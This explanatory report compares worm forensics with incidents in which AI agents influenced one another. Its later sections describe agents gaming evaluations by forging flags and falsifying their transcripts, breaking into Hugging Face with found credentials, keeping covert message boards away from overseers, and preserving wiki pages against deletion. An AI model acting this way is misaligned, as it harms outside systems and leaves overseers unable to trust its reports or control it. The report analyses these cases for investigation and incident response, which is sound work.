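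Researchers can avoid such numbers by making failure more common, as Check Point did by adjusting its scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time. The result is much easier to measure, but it applies to an agent that was already about as likely to break the rule as to follow it. The same eight reversals might have little effect on an agent that breaks the rule once in a thousand runs.

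## How do security investigators tell a worm from many separate break-ins?

Security investigators can seldom run an experiment, because the attack is usually over by the time they study it and nobody would release it again. They have to work from the traces it left. When thousands of computers fail within hours, investigators need to know whether the computers passed something to one another.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so infected machines attack others. In mass exploitation, one attacker uses the same flaw to break into many machines directly. A faulty update comes from a supplier that all the machines trust, and no attacker is involved. If every machine stopped sending traffic as soon as it was affected, the worm would stop spreading, but the attacker would still break into more machines and the supplier would still send out the update.

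### Code Red, MOVEit and CrowdStrike

Code Red was a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft released a fix on June 26, 2001, and the worm appeared on July 12. The first version spread slowly because every copy attacked the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that already had the worm or weren't vulnerable. On July 19, a new version began choosing addresses at random. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours.

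Investigators were monitoring a block of about one in every 256 internet addresses. The block contained almost no computers, so there was little legitimate reason to contact it. An infected machine tried about 11 random addresses per second, so it hit the block roughly every 23 seconds. A single attacker working through a list would have appeared as one source or a few. Instead, the victims were sending the attacks, which is the clearest sign of a worm.

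The first version's fixed list also helped show where the outbreak began. Moore and colleagues worked out the list from the worm's code and found that the first three machines to attack their block weren't on it. They concluded somebody had probably infected those three by hand.

Code Red spread by contagion, but its copies also shared a trigger. Every copy was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month, and most of the infected machines stopped in the hour before midnight. An investigator who saw only that hour would correctly conclude that a common cause had stopped the machines, but would not learn how they had been infected.

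The MOVEit thefts are an example of mass exploitation. MOVEit Transfer is a program organizations use to send files. The CyberWire's *CISA Alert AA23-158A* (2023), an audio version of an official US warning, dates the first attacks to May 27, 2023. The criminal gang CL0P used a previously unknown flaw to plant a program named LEMURLOOT on MOVEit servers. Public tallies later passed 2,000 victim organizations, many of which lost data because a supplier used MOVEit.

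Finding LEMURLOOT on every server didn't rule out a worm, since a worm also leaves the same program on every victim. But unlike a worm, LEMURLOOT gave the gang access to a server's data without attacking other servers. The attacks came from the gang's own infrastructure, and *#StopRansomware* (2023), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, listed internet addresses linked to it. Such lists can contain mistakes. On June 16 CISA removed addresses left over from an earlier campaign against another file-transfer product and added new ones. Attackers can also route their traffic through other people's machines, which makes one attacker look like many.

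The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024 was caused by a faulty update to Falcon, the company's security program, which regularly downloads new files that help it recognize threats. The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices.

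Comparing Windows machines on the same office network shows that the file, Channel File 291, caused the crashes, not a worm. Machines that ran Falcon and fetched the file crashed. Those without Falcon kept working, as did those that were switched off during the 78 minutes when the file was being distributed. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* also notes that Linux and Mac computers don't use the file and were unaffected, but this is weaker evidence because a Windows worm wouldn't have affected them either.

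Recovery also differed. After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, a repaired machine kept working even if the one beside it was still crashing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by July 29. During Code Red, by contrast, so many infected machines were attacking that the worm infected some computers while their owners were installing the patch.

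### Reconstructing the Witty worm

Knowing that an outbreak is a worm doesn't show which machine infected which. In March 2004, the Witty worm spread through a flaw in security software from Internet Security Systems and damaged data on its victims' disks. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) studied 12,451 infected addresses that appeared in the first 75 minutes. They had records from large blocks of unused addresses, which captured less than half a percent of the worm's packets (small units of internet traffic), and they reconstructed most of the rest by calculation.

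This was possible because Witty, like most programs, used a formula that calculates each "random" number from the one before. For example, starting from 7, the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16" gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. Anyone who knows the rule and sees a 6 can work out that 7 came before it and 1 comes next.

Witty's numbers were much larger, and each packet revealed only parts of them. But the missing part of one number had only 65,536 possible values, and only one fitted the rest of the packet. So the researchers could calculate from a single packet which addresses that copy had attacked before and after. Copies sometimes restarted the sequence from the computer's clock. The researchers could recover the new starting points because the clock readings had to advance in step with real time.

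They then had a nearly complete list of each infected machine's targets. When a new victim appeared, they checked which machines had sent a packet to its address in the previous 10 seconds. At its height, the worm sent about 4 million packets per second to 4.3 billion possible addresses, so any given address had about a 1 percent chance of receiving one within 10 seconds. If they found a sender, it was therefore very likely the true source. A plot of the delays between packets and new victims had a sharp peak between 0 and 10 seconds, as expected if these packets caused the infections. Kumar and colleagues left the complete family tree for later work.

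A flaw in Witty's use of random numbers also created something close to a natural experiment. In each full cycle of its random-number formula, the worm attacked most addresses once, about 10 percent of them twice and another 10 percent never. After 1,000 seconds, it had reached half of its eventual victims among the addresses it attacked twice, but only a third among those it attacked once. The formula determined how often each address was attacked, regardless of which machine was there, so hidden differences between machines are unlikely to explain the difference in speed.

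The Witty worm infected some machines too early to have found them by chance. Of the 135 machines infected at one US military site, 110 were infected in the first 10 seconds of the outbreak. Even at the worm's full speed, random attacks would have reached only about one of the 135 in that time. Many of these machines had started attacking before any Witty packet arrived on their local network from another infected machine. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets. Witty therefore began with direct attacks from one source and then spread by contagion.

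The researchers also found the machine that the attacker probably used to launch the worm. It sent valid Witty packets, but its target addresses didn't follow the formula and its packets were all the same size, so it was evidently running a different program. The researchers gave its address, which belonged to a European internet provider, to the police.

### Walking backward through traffic records

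The Witty method depends on knowing the worm's code and on a weakness in its random numbers. *A Spatiotemporal Event Correlation Approach to Computer Security* (Xie, 2005) describes a method that needs only a record of which machine contacted which, and when. Xie calls it the random moonwalk because it moves backward.

The computer picks a recorded contact at random, say from machine D to machine E. It then randomly picks one of the contacts that reached D shortly before, and repeats the process from that contact's sender. After a set number of steps, or when it finds no earlier contact, it starts a new walk from another random contact. After thousands of walks, it lists the contacts it crossed most often.

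The method works because a worm's many later infections trace back to a few early ones. If one machine infects two others, each of those infects two more, and so on, the tenth round contains 1,024 infections, all of which trace back to one of the first two. Many walks that start late in the outbreak will therefore pass through the same few early contacts, while walks through ordinary traffic mostly scatter.

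Xie tested this on four hours of real traffic between 8,040 computers at a university, with records of an artificial worm added. Only about 800 of the 1.5 to 2 million contacts had infected a new machine. Seven or eight of the ten contacts that the walks crossed most often were infections. In one test, each infected machine attacked only once every 50 seconds, less often than the busiest healthy machines sent ordinary traffic. The top 60 contacts in that test were 35 infections, 17 attacks that infected nobody new and 8 ordinary contacts, and a graph of them led back to the machine where the worm had started. The ranking is less accurate further down the list, so the method finds the beginning of an outbreak better than the later infections.

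Sekar, Xie and colleagues (2007), in *Is Host-Based Anomaly Detection + Temporal Correlation = Worm Causality?*, tried to find the contact that infected each machine. They flagged any machine that suddenly began contacting many others, then looked for a recent contact from a machine they had already flagged. On a network of over 16,000 computers, this method was right more than 95 percent of the time for common kinds of worm. It helped that there were few candidate contacts, since more than 90 percent of the computers averaged less than one distinct incoming connection every five minutes.

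A worm can be harder to tell from separate break-ins if it waits before spreading. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, stayed inactive on a newly infected machine for a day before it attacked others. An owner who checked the connections from just before those attacks began would have found nothing unusual.

Tracing is also difficult when several organizations each hold part of the records. *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks* (Xie, Sekar and colleagues) proposes that such organizations search jointly and exchange only records that both sides already have. Companies whose agents meet on a public website might need a similar arrangement.

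### A worm also needs a common flaw

Code Red spread from machine to machine, but it could infect only machines with the same unpatched flaw. Fixing the flaw or blocking the spread would have prevented the infections, just as removing either the trigger or the message would have prevented the fleet failures that needed both.

| | Repair the shared flaw or file | Cut failed machines off from the others |
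|---|---|---|
| Worm | Stops new cases | Stops new cases |
| Mass exploitation | Stops new cases | Does little |
| Faulty update | Stops new cases | Does little |

The effects of partial measures against a worm also multiply. Suppose each infected machine would infect four others if every machine were vulnerable. Patching half the machines cuts R from 4 to 2, and halving the remaining contacts cuts it to the threshold of 1.

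People patch slowly. In late July 2001, the share of Code Red's victims with the patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. The worm started spreading again on August 1, and the share then rose from 32 to 64 percent. The second outbreak reached about 275,000 addresses on its first day, fewer than the first outbreak did, and Moore and colleagues think patching was probably the reason.

AI may weaken this defense. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast traditional worms, which rely on flaws chosen in advance, with worms that use AI agents to adapt. An adaptive worm could use a different flaw on each machine, so patching one flaw wouldn't stop it. Investigators also couldn't recognize its victims by a shared flaw, although they could still see victims attacking others. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*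 that not all experts are alarmed.

### Which signs carry over to AI agents

The CrowdStrike comparison also works well for AI agents. If agents with new instructions misbehave and otherwise similar agents without them don't, the instructions are the likely cause. Agents that misbehave before any other agent's output could have reached them resemble the early Witty cases.

An operator could also imitate the blocks of unused addresses by setting up a mailbox or folder that no task requires. Code Red and Witty hit unused addresses because they chose their targets at random. Agents mostly use what their tasks require, so the operator would have to put the decoy somewhere a misbehaving agent would plausibly look.

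Worm forensics works well largely because a worm is fixed code. A Witty packet that reached a vulnerable machine reliably infected it, and no machine ever started sending Witty packets by itself, so finding the packet that reached a victim was practically the same as finding the cause. In the rate model for agents, this would correspond to a spontaneous rate s of zero and a susceptibility to one message q close to 1. An agent, by contrast, may ignore a message, or may misbehave without having received one. It may also refuse a suggestion at 01:00 and accept the same suggestion at 02:00, whereas a patched computer stays immune to that attack.

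Random moonwalks could mislead for the same reason. If most agents read one notes file, many walks will lead back to whoever wrote in it first, even if the notes influenced nobody. Sekar and colleagues' method would also work less well on agents than on office computers, because an agent that reads a busy message board has far more possible sources.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of a common origin than identical code. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the infectious ideas they bred shared words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes", largely regardless of topic. An investigator who took these words as a sign of common origin could mistake unrelated outbreaks for a single one.

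### Self-replicating prompts outside the laboratory

Some text comes closer to a traditional worm because it contains instructions for an AI system to reproduce the text. An early example from 2024 was Morris II. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024) describes how researchers used it against AI email assistants, which repeated the planted instructions in their own output. Morris II never left a controlled environment, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

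On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses in models, had discovered self-replicating prompts in simulations. Agents copied them into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such prompts, and that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write and send things. These measures roughly correspond to patching and isolation, respectively.

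No self-replicating prompt is publicly known to have spread widely outside a laboratory. The closest case may be one that Reuters reported in September 2026. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), summarizes it. Investigators found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, attributed to OpenAI, on a German wiki for programmers. The agents had left one another advice on cheating at tasks and getting around restrictions.

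When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backups. On June 19 one of them left a note directing readers to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that it would be among the last deleted. The advice could outlast both the agent that wrote it and the original page. But a self-replicating prompt has to make its readers copy it, and these agents may have preserved the pages simply because they were useful.

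## What did the investigation of OpenAI's agent message board establish?

The posts on the German wiki are public, but outsiders can't see which agents read them or why. Investigators had far better records of another message board, which agents set up inside OpenAI's systems in July 2026 and used to organize an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on that board and the report by Wijk and colleagues both appeared on August 26. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both organizations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

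### From a request for help to an attack

ExploitGym is a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a named flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof of success. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package store, a program called Artifactory, which did not keep their activity separate.

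Some of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw could not lead to the flag. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had such a task. It noticed that it could create folders in the package store and that other agents were using it too. Late on July 8 it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents saw the name and replied in the same way, and by July 13 about 1,200 had joined in.

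Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. Many held off submitting them because they believed a second check would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the flags would have earned full marks. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the check worked.

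| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI replaces the package store, which erases the messages on an earlier board |
| July 7, about 21:00 | The first agents in the transcripts start work |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 8, by 17:00 | Agents are using a first new board |
| July 8, about 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 asks for help, which starts the main board |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials |
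| July 11, 04:38 | An agent makes a Hugging Face server disclose internal files |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same time |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

The two reports differ on when the messages began. OpenAI dates the first message after the replacement to 16:01 on July 8. PHASEONE10841 created its first test folders at about that time, seven hours before it wrote to anyone, so OpenAI may have counted a test as a message.

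### What the agents had in common

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so the same weights made its copies likely both to keep looking for a way around an impossible task and to respond to a stranger's request. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often immediately understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense by themselves, and suggest that the reader already had much of the writer's context because both were the same or similar models doing similar work.

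The tasks were another shared factor. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Stuck agents with reasoning left to use seem to have searched the package store for a way out and found one another there.

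This is the notes-file problem on a large scale. The same trouble led agents both to join the board and to cheat, so agents on the board would have cheated more than others even without influencing each other. But an impossible task was not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly among them, more than 4,000 had tasks that no model has solved, yet only about 1,200 agents of any kind joined.

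The new boards also could not have caused one early failure, in which agents reached the public internet, because it happened about 16 hours before the first known message in the new package store.

The strongest evidence of a shared tendency is that agents started two boards on the same day. The first used a different feature of the package store, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about that board when it started the main one about five hours later. But the two boards may not have started fully independently, because each agent could see traces in the store of what others had fetched, even before anyone wrote a message. PHASEONE10841 began its folder names with "zz", and Wijk and colleagues think it may have picked this up from "zzhacked", a repository it came across in the store.

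### A board that came back

OpenAI came close to running a replay with every message removed when it replaced the package store on July 6. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the old store since May 12, when one of them asked for a missing file. The new store started empty and OpenAI had blocked some of the old routes, but agents were using a new board within about 20 hours of starting work. The old messages were clearly not necessary for a board to form.

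The earlier board may still have influenced the July agents through the model's weights, because the internal model was in training while that board existed. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents had occasionally improvised channels for exchanging information, and that training had then reinforced the habit. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A habit that began when one agent read another's note in May could therefore have reached every copy of the model in July, making it a common cause of the July agents' behavior even if it started as contagion.

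OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. These causes are sensible, but "rare" is hard to accept when agents built message boards in May, in June and twice on July 8.

### Evidence that agents influenced one another

Three hours after PHASEONE10841's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. These counts are weaker evidence of contagion than they appear, because the number of posters mainly measures how many agents found the board. The number of new posters also fell to 23 in the second three hours, perhaps because few other agents were exploring the package store that night. PHASEONE10841 wrongly reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realizing that it had inspired them.

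The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence. On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c, probably assigned by another agent, MARB051, found some on the internet and posted them. Early on July 11, 38148c discovered how to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. Another agent did the same and posted its results. MARB051 saw them, dropped its own project and put out an alert. Starting at about 06:00, the share of the board's agents that had joined the attack rose steeply from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

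New arrivals can't explain this rise, because over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours also joined the attack. Agents that found the board after the attack began joined in very soon after arriving, as we would expect if the behavior was spreading from earlier agents to later ones. Neither report mentions an outside event that reached all the agents that morning and could have triggered each of them separately.

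If the 20 percent also applies to the 533, about 107 of them were already involved and about 373 more joined, or 3.5 for each earlier participant. The number may have varied widely between participants, since a single alert may have drawn in hundreds. An average over the whole incident would be even less informative. If all 700 attackers traced back to one first agent and each of the other 699 had one source, R would average 699/700 regardless of how fast the attack had spread.

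Some of these agents might have tried Hugging Face anyway, because OpenAI found that agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. But by July 11 the agents had worked for days without breaking into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds turned to it within hours of one agent's discovery. They were also joining an attack already under way, and Tencent's researchers found, in the study that these incidents prompted, that models continue harmful work more readily than they start it.

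Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

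The agents learned from the board that Hugging Face was vulnerable, whatever they then hoped to find there, although on a quick reading they had the same goal and mostly ignored one another. Agents also leave out the influence of other agents when they explain their actions, as in Check Point's experiment. But one agent in the Hugging Face attack cited both the impossible task and its peers' behavior. It acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

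### Requests that agents would not have made of themselves

Some agents assigned work to others. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget took over its work. While it was active, this successor sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent.

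An assignment shows only that one agent asked another to do something, which the recipient might have done anyway. Requests that went against the recipient's own interests are the exception. Agents on the board wanted to test what happened when a run ended or its target crashed. These tests could ruin the task of whichever agent carried them out, so they recruited agents that had little budget left. One recruit, however, still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run early would be a bad trade. It agreed after others urged it to go ahead. A shared trigger explains that decision poorly, since the agent had considered the same facts before the urging and leaned against ending its run.

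A mistake with a known source can also help distinguish contagion from a common cause. One agent used the timing of two waves of container resets, which returned agents' working environments to an earlier state, to predict another wave. It persuaded other agents to speed up their plans. No wave came at the predicted time, so a wave can't have been the common cause of the change.

Agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent had found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A measure of contagion that counts only misbehavior caused by messages would miss such cases.

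Some agents also influenced others after stopping. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. The two groups had different weights, so this kind of contagion does not need identical copies.

### Inventing the same thing twice

The board also gives unusually clear examples of parallel invention, because investigators could read an agent's reasoning when it did something new. One example is the mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave messages for its owner. An agent created the first clear one on the evening of July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea. It reasoned that mailboxes were not the existing convention and that it might introduce them, so Wijk and colleagues believe it had not copied the first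 agent. Both agents were responding to the same problem, a main list of messages that had grown too long to handle.

About eight hours later, a third mailbox appeared. Within about seven minutes, another agent had looked inside and decided to adopt "this new convention". This is the earliest clear case of copying the investigators found. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

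The folder names alone would have given a confusing history. The first agent used the word "mailbox" and the next two used "inbox", but "inbox" is such an obvious word that the match is very weak evidence that the third copied the second. An investigator without the transcripts might also have assumed that all the later mailboxes derived from the unused first one.

The altering of records followed a similar pattern. Agents wanted to falsify their transcripts, again to fool the check they imagined. On July 9, one agent announced a way to add false output to its transcript, and others reproduced it. At least three agents had apparently managed something similar earlier, but their methods did not spread. One stopped running 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because the attempt had crashed its system. The other two don't seem to have posted ready-to-use code with instructions, as the July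 9 agent did. By the end of July 9, at least 30 agents had altered their records. On July 11, two agents independently developed more powerful methods, the second within half an hour of the first one's announcement.

In all, at least 96 transcripts contain altered records. Most of those agents probably followed posted instructions, but several didn't need them. How far a method spread seems to have depended more on how easy it was to reuse than on who thought of it first. In the formula R = d × q, good instructions raise q, the probability that a reader adopts the behavior.

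The agents' mistaken belief in the second check is harder to classify. The paper that describes ExploitGym was a common cause, since the agents had read it and it gave them reason to expect such a check. Many agents could therefore have made the same mistake without copying one another. But they also told one another about the check on the board. For example, PHASEONE10841 warned its successor that the scoring was strict. The reports do not show how many agents would have believed in the check without the board.

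### Two groups of agents that stopped together

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running. They came from two batches that had started at different times, so they had not all stopped at the same age. The agents also had not discussed running out of budget together. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, which would be a common cause. They don't know what the process was and did not check the ends of the transcripts.

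A smaller group of seven agents had stopped within five minutes on the evening of July 9. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. Just afterward, an agent warned the board to abandon an experiment that volunteers had been running on their own systems, because all the volunteers had gone silent. If the experiment caused this, these agents stopped together because they had joined the same project through the board. Both groups would appear as sudden spikes on a chart of agents stopping, but contact between agents explains only one of them.

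All eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped by early morning on July 12, and activity then fell sharply. Many ordinary participants had stopped as well, so the fall doesn't show how much the attack depended on the coordinators. OpenAI lists further break-ins on July 12 and 13, so the remaining agents could evidently continue without them.

### How much the records can support

Names on the board did not reliably show who wrote a message. One agent accidentally posted as another, and some agents later signed their messages cryptographically to prevent this. To test whether they could identify the writers, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only the likely author for 6, and nothing for one. The transcripts therefore very likely cover the agents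 that wrote more than 94 percent of the messages.

The investigators needed three attempts to reach this point. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and a study based on them could have missed most of the links between agents.

The larger set of 1,196 transcripts has no unexposed group for comparison, because OpenAI selected transcripts that mentioned the board's address and nearly every agent in them had contact with the board. OpenAI must have records of agents that never found the board, because it calculated how participation varied with reasoning, but its report doesn't give the share of those agents that cheated or attacked outside systems.

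The transcripts start before the agents found the board, so each agent's earlier behavior provides a partial baseline. Many agents were already trying to cheat, which is often how they found the board. Contact with the board did not start these agents' misconduct, but it greatly expanded it and gave it new targets. OpenAI also found that agents often turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked, so some of the later misconduct might have occurred without the board.

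Because the agents' launches were staggered, the rise among the 533 agents already on the board is better evidence than the hourly totals. The reconstructed times, which have a median error of 12 seconds, are accurate enough to show a rise that took hours, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. Wijk and colleagues mention inaccurate times as one possible reason some altered records appear to predate the method that spread.

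The transcripts also have gaps. Container resets erased an estimated 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending, so its own earlier output reached it like a message from someone else. The altered records are more troubling. The ones investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize, but a careful forgery would be much harder to spot. Some agents also exchanged files on outside services, where the main record of the board would not show them.

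GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because people could not have read so many long transcripts in six days. Wijk and colleagues say it made errors, missed some altered records and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case it did not state explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. It was also one of the two models in the attack, so it may share the agents' blind spots. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

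It is unknown how many of the 700 attackers would have broken into Hugging Face without the message board. The number is probably small, because the attack relied on discoveries that only a few agents made. Many more would probably have cheated on their own tasks without it. OpenAI could have tested the board's effect on the attack by returning the 533 agents to their state at 05:00 on July 11, withholding the news about Hugging Face from half of them, and counting how many attacked. But after the incident it blocked access to the internal model, even for its own researchers.

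### How agents converged on a German wiki

The investigators of the German wiki, DSEWiki, had only the public posts to work with. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the report that Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on September 4. The agents were doing web research, apparently against a time limit. According to the researchers' account in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. However, DSEWiki's old software accepted edits through a kind of request that OpenAI's controls treated as reading.

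The agents used the site to share answers and ways around restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves. The number of agents is uncertain, because one agent can use several names and two agents can choose the same one. OpenAI disputes that the activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

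It is less clear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* explains it as a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But DSEWiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so it hardly stood out. If ten agents each chose independently among 100 equally suitable wikis, the chance of all ten picking the same one would be one in a billion billion. Either the model strongly preferred this site or the agents led one another to it.

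The choice of software is easier to explain by common knowledge, since separate agents could easily have had the same idea. While looking for such boards, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, to list old forums and wikis that might accept edits in this way. The second wiki program it named was UseModWiki, whose family includes DSEWiki's software.

The agents may then have gathered on one site by trial and error. On May 11, about two weeks before the first posts on DSEWiki, agents left test edits on another wiki's practice page. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried a variety of venues, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites. An agent that found a page of useful answers had a reason to stay and add to it, which would make the page more useful to the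 next agent. If this is what happened, a common cause sent the agents looking for old wikis and contagion concentrated them on one.

Willison suggests another possibility. If the agents were in training, success on DSEWiki could have trained the model to look there, so later copies could have gone to the site without reading the posts. OpenAI could test this by giving new copies of the model the same task without access to the posts and counting how often they try DSEWiki first.

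The researchers believe that these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Agents in both groups gave things names that began with a row of Zs. In the package store, this put messages at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. On the wiki, it put backup copies at the end of the alphabet, where the moderator would reach them last. Since each group had its own reason to use the Zs, the similarity is weak evidence that either group learned the trick from the other.

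### What the moderator's deletions reveal

A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and began deleting them by hand. This unplanned test of removing messages while leaving the channel open made little difference to the volume. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator was at one point deleting about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400. If every page attracted the same number of readers, immediately removing a quarter of the pages would cut R by a quarter, for example from 4 to 3, and the behavior would keep spreading.

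The deletions also show that the agents were paying attention to the board itself. The June 19 notice about a backup page makes sense only as a message to other agents, whereas a shared task can explain why many agents post similar answers. The wiki's public history doesn't show how many agents followed the notice, because it records edits but not reads.

The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, which could help measure copying. A page's place in the alphabet has little to do with how useful its answers are, so an analyst could compare topics whose pages had already been deleted with topics whose pages remained. Agents were probably finding answers separately if they kept posting the same ones at the same rate on both sets of topics, and copying if answers on the deleted topics became rarer or took longer to appear. The comparison would work only until June 19, when agents began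 to choose names that would escape deletion.

The edits stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, as Willison notes, so the sudden end is not evidence that the moderator had succeeded. On July 1 and 2, agents posted on the wiki again, about a different topic. They may have found the surviving pages through a search or known about the site from training. OpenAI's logs could show which, if they record whether those agents searched for the wiki or went straight to its address.

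## How should the diagnosis change the response to an incident?

OpenAI had to respond to its agents' message board long before anyone understood how the agents influenced one another. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted staff that agents were scanning the internal research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. On July 5, after the store crashed, responders treated the problem as a break-in. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, but the agents still had impossible tasks and soon had a new board.

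### Repairs for contagion

If agents are influencing one another, the operator has to separate them. The operator first closes the channels between them, then isolates every agent that received the bad output, including those that still behave well, because some of them may act on it later. The read log shows which agents received the output, and tracing it backward may lead to the agent that wrote it. The operator clears shared files, caches and saved memories last, because exposed agents that can still write to them may put the bad output back.

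Reid and colleagues describe how a shared file can make a mistake persist. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked for it. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Deleting the file and any mention of it in the agents' memories would probably have worked better than correcting the agents.

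Isolation also affects many agents that would never have misbehaved. In the notes-file example, 450 of the 500 readers had deleted nothing. If the software saved checkpoints, the operator can restore each reader to just before it opened the file and keep most of its work.

### Repairs for a common cause

If a shared trigger caused the incident, the operator has to remove it, for example by withdrawing impossible tasks or restoring the previous model or instructions. Running agents may also need a restart, because a faulty instruction stays in their contexts after someone corrects the original. The operator should also check copies that had no contact with the failed ones, such as those working in another department or for another customer, because they could have encountered the same trigger.

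A company that mistakes a common cause for contagion may never check those copies. Its repair may also appear to work when it did nothing. Suppose hard batches caused the deletions, but the company blamed the notes file and removed it at 3 a.m., when every copy that was going to give up had already done so. The deletions would stop anyway, and the company might hand out equally hard batches the next night.

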